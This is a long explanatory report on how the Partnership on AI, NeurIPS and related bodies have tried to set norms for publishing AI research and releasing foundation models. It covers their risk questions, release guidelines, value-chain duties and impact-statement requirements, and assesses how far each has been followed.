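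The Partnership uses face-swapping to explain why motivation matters. When a technique has obvious risks, readers need to know its legitimate uses, such as digital effects in films, to weigh those risks. Researchers should also point to countermeasures, such as software that detects manipulated video. The Partnership does not insist that every project have a social purpose.

Other researchers need to know how much computing power was used so they can repeat the work and estimate its environmental impact. The figure also indicates who could afford to train a similar model. If the team used eight graphics processors for three days, or 576 processor-hours, a copy would cost about $1,150 at two dollars an hour, which many amateurs could afford. This estimate is rough because it leaves out data, failed attempts and expertise. Publishing the figure also helps would-be copycats work out how much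 to budget.

The second recommendation is to make conversations about consequences a normal part of research. The Partnership said most research institutions lacked this habit. It suggests holding a seminar, asking colleagues and supervisors what they foresee, working with people from other disciplines, and writing fiction about how the technology might be used. The face-swapping team could ask someone who works with stalking victims what an abusive former partner would do with the tool. The answer might lead the team to a safer design or a new research question, such as how to mark the output so others can recognise it.

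### The questions for thinking about risk

The Partnership on AI also published questions for researchers to ask themselves before publication. For some of these, researchers imagine that an assistant comes to their desk two weeks after publication with a look of dread, and they have to explain what has happened. They also imagine regretting the publication a year later, and then regretting that they did not publish. The last question is a useful check on caution, because withholding research also has drawbacks.

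Other questions resemble a security analysis. They cover who would want to misuse the work and whether those people have the money, data and skill to do it, what it would cost to adapt the system (for example, by fine-tuning it on new data), and how soon another group would make the same discovery. The list also covers which communities could suffer most, whom the researchers should warn before publication, and whether a partial release would reduce the danger.

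The questions about resources are especially informative for face-swapping because people who misuse it can need different resources, and a precaution that stops one person may not stop another. A political forger may need a convincing voice and a way to spread the video, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may need only a photograph and a group chat.

The questions don't produce a score or a decision, so two teams could answer them honestly and still choose differently. The Partnership called the guide a first draft, and the project's web page still describes its resources as "works-in-progress". The guide lacked a taxonomy of harms and a map of the kinds of people who might misuse research.

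### How much reflection a paper needs

The Partnership asks authors to concentrate on the capability that their own paper adds, and to cite earlier work on the dangers it shares with similar research. For example, any paper on face-swapping could contribute to fake sexual images, so readers would learn little from seeing the same warning repeated in each one.

In this case, the team would cite an existing discussion of fake video and then explain what changes when one photograph is enough to make one. Celebrities were already at risk because thousands of pictures of them are online, but the new method also puts at risk a teacher whose only public picture is on the school's website.

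The amount of reflection should also be proportional to the contribution. If another team made an existing method slightly faster, a sentence and a citation might be enough. The team with the single-photograph method should give readers a fuller discussion. Campbell explained in an interview, summarised in *Should all AI research be published?* (Harris, 2021), that norms are useful only if researchers are willing and able to follow them, and that the vast majority of machine-learning papers make small advances. A heavy burden on all of them would encourage teams to ignore the norm, and even one team that ignores it can undermine the restraint of the others.

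However, the Partnership acknowledges that an incremental improvement might be enough to make a harmful technology spread widely. It leaves such cases to the separate risk review in its sixth recommendation, because asking authors to list well-known harms again would achieve little. The rule also does little about what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the "slow drip", since every team in a long series of small advances can truthfully say that it added very little.

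Proportionality also gives authors a reason to play down their contribution. The Partnership recognises this problem but offers no remedy. Peer review partly counters it, because reviewers tend to reject papers that seem trivial.

### Advice for research leaders

Under the third recommendation, research leaders would review possible consequences earlier, starting when a team is choosing its project and can still change its plans easily. If the team deals with risks early, a conference should rarely have to withhold the finished paper.

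The Partnership gives examples of research that embarrassed the institutions behind it. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after launch, because it had picked up abusive language from users. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew a collection of images whose labels contained slurs. The Partnership says only that more forethought might have prevented some of these incidents. That caution is fair, since nobody knows what an earlier review would have found.

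Leaders can ask about consequences whenever a researcher proposes an idea. They can hold exercises in which one group invents misuses and another invents safeguards, add a social scientist to the team, and consult people whom the technology might harm. If they find a serious risk, they should help the researchers change the project. The Partnership also encourages leaders to publish how their reviews work, because companies rarely reveal the details.

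An early review could change the face-swapping project. Film studios can photograph an actor hundreds of times, so they may not need a method that works from one picture. The leader might suggest improving the older method instead. That would serve the stated purpose without exposing people who have only one photograph online.

The Partnership doubts that existing university ethics boards could review AI research for its effects on society. In the United States, institutional review boards protect participants in federally funded research, but much AI research is privately funded, and the boards generally do not consider effects on wider society. The Partnership proposes a lighter process. It admits that this would be less rigorous, but researchers could use it to practise and to learn what a more formal system would need. Even a light process burdens a small laboratory proportionally more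 than a large company, so the Partnership suggests identifying low-risk work quickly and letting it proceed.

The fourth recommendation is to commend researchers who identify negative consequences. Researchers may not report them for fear of losing a grant, a publication or their reputation, or because a review could give a competitor time to publish first. If a doctoral student notices that the face-swapping method works on school photographs, the leader should thank the student publicly, even if the discovery delays the paper.

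This recommendation is the least concrete of the six. The Partnership asks leaders to set an example but doesn't say how to protect someone whose warning costs the laboratory money. It later gave conferences more specific options in *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), a joint report with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The report suggests rewarding authors who handle ethical questions well with keynote talks, free registration and prizes on a par with the best-paper award.

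### Advice for conferences and journals

Researchers need publications to get jobs, grants and promotions, which gives conferences and journals considerable influence. Conferences and journals also have reputations to protect. In June 2020, a large group of researchers signed an open letter to the publisher Springer opposing a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A university press release had announced that Springer would publish it. Springer replied that it had only considered the paper for a conference series and had rejected it. The Partnership cites this case as a warning to publishers that have no clear procedure.

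Its fifth recommendation is that ordinary peer review should assess how well a paper discusses the consequences of the research. A conference could require an impact statement, request supplementary material or let authors discuss consequences wherever they fit in the paper. It may need to relax its page limit to make room. Reviewers would check whether the discussion is thorough and relevant, much as they check whether authors know the earlier literature. The Partnership also wants publishers to provide examples of good statements.

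A reviewer of the face-swapping paper might object that the authors discuss celebrities but ignore private individuals. The authors could then improve the discussion. The reviewer would not decide at this stage whether the method is too dangerous to publish.

The sixth recommendation leaves that decision to the separate process, in which experts from several fields would examine papers that meet the usual standard but seem to pose a significant risk. They would first look for ways to publish the work in some form, for example by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The face-swapping team might publish its findings and a detector but share the code only with laboratories that work on detection.

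### Why the two judgements are separate

Suppose two teams submit the same face-swapping method to a conference. One discusses stalking and fake sexual images at length, while the other mentions only film effects. If the conference judged danger by what each team wrote, it might reject the honest team and accept the evasive one, and authors would soon learn not to discuss possible harms.

Under the Partnership's proposal, the reviewers would credit the first team for its discussion and criticise the second for its omissions. The risk experts would then examine what the method can do, which is the same in both cases. They also need different skills from the reviewers, since someone who can check a neural network may know little about harassment. The Montreal institute's scoring method would have left both judgements to the same reviewers.

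The separation does not fully protect authors who are candid about risks. The Partnership warns against basing the decision *solely* on the risks that authors identify, so the experts may still take them into account. A frank paragraph could also draw the experts' attention to the paper, and the resulting delay would penalise its authors in a field where teams race to publish. The arrangement is fair only if someone also looks for dangers in papers whose authors mention none. The Partnership leaves each venue to decide who does this, who sits on the expert panel and how much risk is too much.

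The panel may also review a paper after the team has posted it and its code online, when the conference can withhold only its endorsement and the resulting publicity. This is one reason the Partnership wants leaders to review projects early.

### The risks of the advice itself

The Partnership devotes a chapter to ways in which its own recommendations could do harm.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Safeguard offered |
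|---|---|---|
| Cost | Researchers and overworked reviewers lose time | A database of expert reviewers, which did not yet exist |
| Resentment | Slow or unclear rules turn reflection into paperwork | A list of mistakes to avoid |
| False security | People think they have found every danger and stop looking | Only a reminder that reflection should continue |
| Perverse incentives | Authors hide risks, or their warnings give others ideas | A decision that does not rest only on the authors' account, and cuts to dangerous passages |
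| Curtailed inquiry | Researchers avoid basic science with no obvious benefit | Restrictions only in rare cases |
| Subjectivity | People and cultures disagree about what counts as harm | Forums for discussion, and human rights law as a guide |

The Partnership does not estimate how many hours following its advice would take, so it is not yet clear whether the benefits justify the time. Its list of mistakes to avoid is practical: asking for statements without giving examples, letting reviews fall behind the pace of research, and leaving authors to guess how reviewers reach their decisions. But a conference needs staff and money to avoid these mistakes.

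A false sense of security may be the hardest problem to solve. A long section on risks can reassure readers even if it misses the most important one. Companies could also exploit this. For example, a firm that sells a face-swapping app could write at length about energy use and hardly mention what customers do with the app. The Partnership foresees that companies might distract attention from their core business this way, but its reminder to keep reflecting would not stop them.

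A public discussion of misuse can also be an attention hazard. Authors could submit the full discussion to reviewers and publish a shortened version. Reviewers would still benefit, but other researchers could not learn from the omitted part.

On curtailed inquiry, the Partnership says that publishing as widely as possible is the responsible choice for most research. It would restrict publication only where the risks outweigh the benefits, but it offers no method for comparing them. Reviewers who disagree about the benefits of face-swapping would therefore disagree about whether to restrict it.

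Human rights law gives people from different cultures a shared starting point. It can establish, for example, that fake sexual images threaten someone's privacy, but it does not set a threshold for how likely the harm must be before a conference may hold back a paper. The Partnership also notes that most AI papers are in English, which makes it harder for many authors to express ethical nuances. It suggests that workshops accept stories or parables as well as standard statements.

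### What the Partnership left undone

The white paper does not define which research is risky. The Partnership suggested that the field might develop risk levels similar to those of biological laboratories, and listed some warning signs. Research might deserve extra scrutiny if it:

- makes an activity possible on a far larger scale
- affects vulnerable communities or uses protected characteristics such as race
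- makes a significant advance in a contentious area
- departs radically from common methods
- allows machines to impersonate people
- could infringe human rights or weaken institutions.

The face-swapping paper would show several of these signs. But the Partnership did not say how many levels there should be, which signs lead to which level or what precautions each level requires. It stressed that research with these signs needs scrutiny but is not inherently bad. Until the field agrees on levels, one conference may reject a paper as too risky while another accepts it unchanged.

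The pool of experts also remained a proposal. On its project page, the Partnership suggested that security specialists, social scientists, representatives of affected communities and science fiction writers could advise on difficult decisions. They would sign confidentiality agreements so that companies could consult them safely, and researchers who followed their advice might receive a certificate. Payment is an obstacle because reviewers usually work for free, and community representatives often can't treat reviewing as part of a salaried job, as professors can.

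The Partnership also asked the field to consider an advisory body like the US one for biosecurity, and to settle conflicts between academic and corporate research. One idea was for authors to disclose any changes their company had made to a paper. The Partnership did not know how to enforce this.

### Follow-up since 2021

The clearest response came from the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which published an editorial, *How to be responsible in AI publication* (2021), thirteen days after the white paper appeared. The editorial welcomed the advice as timely. The journal also announced that it would ask for an ethics statement when research involves identifying people or related sensitive data, according to *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022). Because the editorial cited the white paper, the link between the advice and the rule is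 documented. However, Liesbeth Venema of the same journal had contributed to the white paper, so this is weak evidence that the advice persuaded outsiders. The rule is also narrower than the fifth recommendation, which covers all papers.

In February 2022, the Partnership, CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute brought conference organisers and ethics specialists together to compare experiences. Participants recommended combining checklists with open-ended statements, training reviewers through exercises, and inviting people affected by AI and compensating them for their time. They also suggested rolling deadlines to give authors more time to reflect. In their report that July, the three organisations were still proposing a shared list of experts, more than a year after the white paper had called for one.

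By December 2022, ethics reviews at AI conferences and journals had "yet to be widely adopted", according to Srikumar and colleagues. Several of them worked at the Partnership or had contributed to the white paper, so they had no obvious reason to understate the white paper's success. They noted that the leading computer vision conferences, where a paper on face-swapping might naturally be submitted, had not introduced such reviews, although their research is often closer to practical use than the work at NeurIPS. Srikumar and colleagues called for more experiments and for studies of what the reviews achieve. They thought voluntary reviews might be an easier start and would give authors less reason to game the process.

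Guidelines for computing conferences have since taken up related questions. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) covers the disclosure of security flaws, the growing popularity of preprints, and ways to include ethics review in publication review. It also warns universities that researchers who take more care may seem less productive if promotion committees only count papers. The overlap suggests that the Partnership identified lasting problems, but it does not show that the white paper influenced the guidelines.

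## What does the Partnership's guidance for releasing foundation models say?

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* came out in October 2023 and contains 22 voluntary guidelines for organisations that train foundation models, which the Partnership calls model providers. A provider selects its type of model and type of release on a website, which then displays the guidelines that apply. However, for an open release of a frontier model (one well beyond the current state of the art), the website displays only advice to begin with a more limited release.

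### From papers to models

The Partnership's 2021 guidance addressed researchers, research leaders and publishers. Its 2023 guidance addressed model providers, because many other companies build on their models and providers had little direction from regulation or shared practice. The 2023 guidance also expanded the subject from publication to the whole life of a model, from initial planning to retirement.

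The work began in December 2022, when the Partnership formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI. The committee's members came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union, the funder Omidyar Network and several research institutes, according to the Partnership's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*. The Partnership first called the project "Shared Protocols". It held a workshop with IBM in April 2023 that brought together 40 experts, including representatives of 12 providers, according to an email from the Partnership quoted by the blogger Boucher.

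Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership led the drafting. Her working group had 15 members: eight from technology companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five from research institutes and non-profits, and two from the Partnership. More than 40 institutions took part in the wider process. As in 2021, the Partnership cautioned against reading the guidance as the view of any contributor or their employer.

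The Partnership on AI (2023) launched the guidance in London on 24 October, eight days before the British government's summit on AI safety. It invited public comments until 15 January 2024 and expected to publish an updated version that spring.

### Choosing a model type and a release type

The provider first chooses one of three model types.

| Model type | Definition | Examples in the guidance |
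|---|---|---|
| Specialised narrow purpose | Designed for narrowly defined tasks, with limited general capabilities and less potential for harm across contexts | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Generates synthetic text, images, audio or video, for one task or many; also covers narrow models in high-consequence fields such as biology | Voice cloning, code generation, GPT-4, Claude, Llama |
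| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | A cutting-edge general-purpose model that significantly advances capabilities across text, images and other media compared with the state of the art | Extremely large models that handle several media |

The Partnership on AI lists questions to help providers choose a model's type, and a single "yes" can be enough. A model may count as frontier if it is significantly more capable than existing models, if its size or computing power greatly exceeds current standards, if it shows more ability to teach itself than current AI, or if its provider lets it execute commands or act directly in the real world. The Partnership advises providers who cannot decide between two types to choose the more capable one.

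There are four release types.

| Release type | Definition |
|---|---|
| Open access | The public gets at least the weights, and perhaps code and data, for free or under a commercial licence |
| Restricted API and hosted access | People use the model through a controlled API, cloud platform or interface and never possess it |
| Closed development | Only staff and a few outside testers have access, before any public release |
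| Research release | A restricted release that demonstrates a concept or technique and would need much more work before commercial use; small individual projects do not count |

A provider that plans a staged release selects its current stage and returns to the website before the next one. It should also go through the guidelines again after a major update, for example if it adds video to a text-only model.

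Each guideline describes baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, recommended practices that go further, or both. The number of guidelines varies a great deal:

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Closed | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | None | 22 | 8 | 13 |

The Partnership says its lists of guidelines are longer for more capable models and for more widely available ones. This is broadly true for capability, but the lists for open-access models are no longer than those for restricted access. Specialised models with restricted access get one more guideline than open ones, on letting outsiders inspect the model and its training data. The Partnership may have assumed that anyone can inspect an open model, but open weights do not reveal the training data.

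The counts also don't show that a guideline can be stricter for one type of model than another. For example, looking for new kinds of risk is a minimum for providers of closed advanced models but only a recommendation for providers of closed specialised models.

### Three checklists compared

In November 2024, the Partnership on AI published separate checklists for three combinations. Its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that these combinations call for distinct approaches.

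The checklist for frontier models with restricted access is the longest, with all 22 guidelines. Before development, the provider forecasts what the model will be able to do and writes a "pre-systems card", which describes the planned training data, safety tests and team. The Partnership on AI also recommends a written "safety case" that explains why the model is safe enough to develop. The provider then starts with a small version, tests it, corrects its forecasts and tries the model in a limited setting before a full release.

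Before releasing a model, the provider should give outside researchers enough access, computing power and time to test it properly. The provider should publish a "key ingredient list" covering details such as computing power, size and training data, but may leave out anything that carries "sufficient risk of harm". It should verify users' identity or eligibility, limit their requests and filter content. After the release, it should monitor use and report serious incidents to regulators. It should also decide in advance when it would restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it or permanently retire it.

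Other guidelines concern society more broadly. The provider should pay the people who label its data more than the local living wage, assess the model's effects on human rights and disclose severe risks to the labour market. The provider itself decides which risks count as severe, after consulting experts and affected communities.

The checklist for closed frontier models has eight guidelines. They cover new risks, gradual development, cybersecurity, risk management, internal tests, red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave), fair treatment of data workers, and environmental impact. The Partnership on AI used a different format for advanced models with open access, listing 15 measures and dividing them among the provider and other companies.

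| Practice | Frontier, restricted | Advanced, open | Frontier, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety tests and red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited trial before wider release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-management structure, cybersecurity, data workers' pay, environmental costs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits, monitoring, incident reports, plans for retiring the model | Yes | Yes | No |
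| Pre-systems card, human rights assessment, labour-market risks | Yes | No | No |
| Licence against harmful uses, digital fingerprints, moderation by hosting services | No | Yes | No |

No practice appears only in the closed checklist. The open checklist that providers download omits several practices that have little to do with openness, such as paying data workers a living wage. The website still includes these practices among its 19 guidelines for the same combination.

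A more serious problem is that a company could follow the closed checklist and put a frontier model into a product with millions of users without monitoring the model or reporting incidents. On the website, closed development is a stage before any public release, so it makes sense to leave out monitoring how the public uses the model. But in the November 2024 checklists, the Partnership applies the same category to models that companies build directly into products without releasing them separately. The Partnership expected this practice to become more common, as it had with the systems that recommend videos or posts.

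Some of this may be careless editing. The Partnership on AI put the definition of restricted access at the top of its checklist for closed models. On its website, the cybersecurity guideline for closed frontier models has the text about pre-systems cards where the cybersecurity text should be. The checklist corrects this but does not mention the cards, so it is unclear whether the Partnership ever wanted them for closed models.

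### Open release of a frontier model

The 2023 guidance lists no practices for the open release of a frontier model and covers the subject in two short paragraphs. The Partnership recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have established confidence in their risk management. It reasons that such models may have capabilities that nobody has tested enough in use. Open access may become viable as practices mature and if providers demonstrate adequate safeguards.

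Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) summarised this as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. Boucher called it a fancier way to tell providers "don't do that". Both summaries leave out the word "initially", but they describe the practical effect well. The guidance has no list of next steps for a provider that has finished a restricted release and wants to publish the weights, and no test for whether the provider's safeguards are adequate.

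The Partnership repeated this advice unchanged in its submission to a US agency in early 2024, in its report on open models that July and in the open-access checklist that November. The July report lists only two of the four signs of a frontier model, self-learning and real-world action, but this looks like a loose summary because the checklists kept all four. In the same report, the Partnership acknowledges that nobody had yet worked out which level of risk should count against open release, and that the criteria for requiring a staged release were still under debate.

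When the guidance appeared, the Partnership classed even GPT-4 as advanced rather than frontier, so the frontier category was mostly for future systems. The sign about real-world action has since become much less selective. Read literally, it covers any model whose provider lets it run commands on a computer, which is now an ordinary feature of AI agents. The sign also depends on what the provider offers, not on what the model can do. A company that publishes weights without any tools could argue that it has not enabled any action, although others can quickly connect the same weights to such tools.

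A model's category can also change. A frontier model must surpass the state of the art, so it counts only as advanced once competitors catch up, and the 19 guidelines for open release then apply. In effect, the Partnership advises delaying open release until competitors have similar models. This makes sense if a model adds little danger once similar ones are available, but less sense if every leading model has the same untested capability.

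### Dividing the duties for open models

Public comments on the guidance drew attention to what happens after an open model is released, when other people adapt it, host it and build products with it. Open models were common by then. The Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* cites 149 new foundation models in 2023, of which 65.7% were open, compared with 33.3% in 2021. On 11 April 2024, the Partnership and GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, brought 50 experts together to discuss who should do what.

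Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) published the results that July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. The value chain is all the companies and people involved in producing and using a model, from chip makers to people who chat with it. The report proposes 15 measures: ten to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Four groups are mainly responsible for carrying them out.

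| Group | Example | Typical duties | Measures with main responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Meta, with Llama | Filter training data, test the model, write instructions and a licence | 12 |
| Model adapters | The developers of Meditron, a medical version of Llama | Add protections suited to the new use | 1 |
| Hosting services | Hugging Face | Moderate uploaded models and act against violations | 5 |
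| Application developers | Midjourney | Filter and label output, monitor use, suspend users | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 15 because groups share some duties. Providers are still mainly responsible for 12 of the 15 measures, so the report adds duties for other companies more than it relieves providers of theirs.

To limit fake sexual images, for example, the provider would screen its training data, and both the provider and the adapter would install filters. The hosting service would enforce rules against models made to produce such images. The application developer would add detection and a way to report abuse, and a social network would limit the spread of any images that still appear. Each step could catch what an earlier one missed. But a person who downloads the weights and runs the model at home avoids the hosting service's monitoring and the application developer's controls.

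Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge such gaps. Hosting services can more easily act against registered users who upload a model than against people who download it. A licence that forbids harmful uses may drive users towards less restricted models that are also less safe. If a hosting service reviewed every model before upload, it might become a publisher instead of a neutral platform. They also warn that when many companies are involved, each may expect another to act, and none may take responsibility.

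The report also shows a weakness in the 2023 guidance. For advanced open models, the baseline includes safety features that users "cannot" easily remove after release. In 2024, Srikumar and colleagues described research on such features as still at an early stage and asked providers to invest in it, so the suggested minimum required something providers did not reliably know how to do.

In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub counted about 1.6 million AI-related projects on its platform, so duties for hosting services would affect it directly. The report still gave those services five duties, but it presented the most burdensome one, review before upload, only as an option for models that meet specific criteria.

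### The submission to NTIA

In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on foundation models with open weights. The Partnership on AI made four recommendations:

1. NTIA should consult widely, with equal opportunities for companies, universities and civil society.
2. It should promote voluntary frameworks, including the Partnership's own guidance.
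3. It should recommend restrictions on any foundation model, open or closed, only if the best available evidence shows that they are necessary and proportionate.
4. It should recommend special restrictions on open models only for risks that come specifically from the wide availability of the weights.

The fourth recommendation is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose criminals can write equally convincing phishing emails with an open model and a hosted one. A rule that covered only the open model would deprive honest users of the weights, while criminals could still use the hosted model. But if the hosted model's provider could detect and block the criminals, the open model would pose an additional risk, and a special rule might be justified. The Partnership says such a difference could arise because a provider cannot reverse an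 open release and can hardly monitor what happens afterwards.

This standard is in tension with the advice on frontier models. The Partnership wrote that even specific safety guidance for open models is warranted only if their risks are greater than those of closed models or different in kind. Yet it advises against immediate open release of frontier models because their risks are unknown. It argues that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and that providers can't take back the weights if they do. That is a reasonable case for caution, but it is based on what might happen rather than on the evidence the fourth recommendation calls for. The conflict is milder in practice because the guidance is voluntary and the recommendation concerns government rules.

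### Can anyone measure compliance?

Some parts of the guidance are easy to check. An outsider can see whether a provider has published a key ingredient list or a licence, and an auditor with access to the contracts could compare data workers' pay with the local living wage.

The terms that decide which list applies are much vaguer. The guidance does not define what it means to "significantly" advance capabilities, or how much computing power would "greatly exceed" current standards. Two companies could therefore classify the same model differently, and a company that wants to publish its weights has a reason to call the model advanced. The rule to choose the higher type when in doubt helps only if the company admits doubt.

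The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Some open models below it appeared to be exempt, according to Stanford HAI. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds the threshold. The Partnership chose not to rely on size because a small model for biology may be more dangerous than a large one for conversation. Its approach is more sensible about risk but harder to enforce. It could have made enforcement easier by publishing worked examples of borderline models.

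### Revisions and follow-up since 2024

The Partnership promised to update its categories regularly and to have a group study how providers applied the guidance, with case examples or analysis every year. The first promise has lapsed, at least for now. In July 2026, the latest update on the guidance's website was the July 2024 announcement of the value-chain report, and the site still listed Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in early 2024, as an example of a chatbot. The project page, the Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, had no entries after November 2024. There is no sign of a revised version from 2025 or 2026.

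The Partnership did follow up on part of the second promise. In 2025 it published a method for tracking progress, and in 2026 it applied the method to 13 providers. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists them: Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

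It rated the progress of the leading providers and of the rest on four practices:

| Practice | Leading providers | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of policy | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

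The Partnership's summary gives both ratings for the rest of the field on the first practice, without explaining the difference.

Some findings match particular guidelines. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse are. Providers measure environmental effects in different ways, so the results are hard to compare. They have published no research on risks of abuse in the hiring and treatment of workers, although all of the guidance's lists include fair treatment of data workers. Reporting on open models is particularly difficult in practice.

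The report is the best available evidence on how providers' practices after releasing a model compare with the guidance. It does not examine whether providers chose the right release type, wrote pre-systems cards or held back a frontier model, which are the questions that matter most for release norms. The ratings also do not show that the guidance caused any of the progress, and no provider appears to have published an account of following it.

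### Company influence

The Partnership's website quotes ten people in support of the guidance. All ten sat on its board, on the steering committee or in the working group at some point, so their praise is not independent. Joelle Pineau of Meta, then vice-chair of the board, called the framework one of the most comprehensive for open releases. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union was more reserved, calling the guidance a critical contribution to public discussion but writing that updated regulation was urgently needed.

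The best-known complaint about company influence came before the guidance, in 2020, when the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership because it saw a shrinking role for civil society. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, it also objected that member companies had not changed in any meaningful way. More than half the members at the time were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, but this majority had not given them the influence Access Now wanted. In the 2023 working group, such groups did not have a majority. The Partnership's rule against earmarked funding does not affect who drafts the guidance.

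The guidance's content gives mixed evidence of company influence. Companies that sell hosted access benefit from the advice against immediate open release of frontier models, and companies that keep their models closed get a short checklist with no independent audit. But the longest list, and the most expensive to follow, applies to hosted frontier models, the main business of several companies in the working group. Meta, which publishes weights, also took part and had no obvious reason to want the frontier advice. The Partnership circulated a "Version 0" in 2023, and comparing it with the final text could show which demands became weaker or stronger.

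## Have impact statements and checklists at conferences changed anything?

In March 2018, Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues published a proposal on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. They wanted peer reviewers to require authors to discuss the harm their research might do as well as its benefits. Researchers already need good reviews to publish, so the proposal needed no new institution. NeurIPS adopted a version of it in 2020, and other AI conferences have introduced similar rules.

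Conference requirements for impact statements and checklists have plainly affected what authors write. One study, from 2026, has measured whether authors change their research in response, and its results were discouraging. The effect on what authors release is still largely unmeasured.

### The broader impact statement of 2020

NeurIPS asked all authors to discuss "the broader impact of their work, including possible societal consequences", both good and bad, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022). The conference offered a few examples and a link to advice by Hecht, but no specific guidelines of its own, according to *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020).

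NeurIPS let authors write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application, according to its answers to authors' questions, which were quoted on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. This exemption makes sense for a proof, but a general method can have the most uses, including harmful ones. The blogger, who did not publish at NeurIPS, found that working out the official messages felt "a bit like doing a puzzle".

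Authors were divided too. Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers reached through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, and 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement. Some called it too broad, and some did not feel qualified to assess the effects of their work. Theorists were as evenly split as the other respondents.

About three quarters of the respondents had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of them spent less than two hours on their impact statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored the statements, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another valued the requirement because it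 forced researchers to reflect.

The survey is small, and its respondents chose to take part, so its percentages are rough estimates for a conference with more than 9,000 submissions. The most practical result is that 92% wanted examples of good statements, which the Partnership on AI later advised conferences to provide.

Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 impact statements and sorted their contents by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the analysis covered whether authors expected good or bad consequences, how specific and certain the authors were, which areas they mentioned (such as privacy, jobs and the environment) and what remedies they recommended. Ashurst and colleagues then collected all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference and examined how seriously authors had engaged with the task and whether this differed by subject, region and type of employer.

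*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) summarises these and similar studies as finding that authors vary in how they discuss harms and struggle to put ethical principles into practice. The studies describe what authors wrote when a conference asked them to, with no comparable statements from earlier years, so they cannot show whether being asked changed anyone's mind.

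The requirement lasted one year. The organisers of the 2021 conference reviewed it, partly through a survey of authors, and replaced it with a checklist. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that NeurIPS still encouraged an impact statement but no longer required one, and narrowed its subject to negative effects. NeurIPS also published ethics guidelines, which covered questions such as whether authors' data identified individuals or contained bias against particular groups.

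### The checklist and its safeguards question

The NeurIPS checklist covers reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. The 2026 instructions, printed in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about email assistants, tell authors to answer each question "yes", "no" or "N/A" and to justify the answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. It asks reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation, and it publishes the final checklist with the paper.

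The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. Its guidelines mention usage rules, restricted access and safety filters as possible safeguards. This question is the closest NeurIPS comes to a release norm for models, and it applies to everyone who submits a paper.

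Authors decide for themselves whether their model has a high risk of misuse. A team that considers its image generator harmless can answer "N/A". In the 2026 instructions, "N/A" can also mean that the information is not available, so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the team ruled out a danger or never looked for one. A "yes" means that the paper describes safeguards, but they may be easy to remove, and the question does not require anyone to test them.

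NeurIPS prints authors' answers to the safeguards question with their papers, but nobody appears to have published a count of them. The nearest evidence comes from EMNLP, a language technology conference that uses a similar checklist of 23 questions and published the answers for its 2025 papers. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used software to extract the answers from 3,214 papers and checked a sample by hand.

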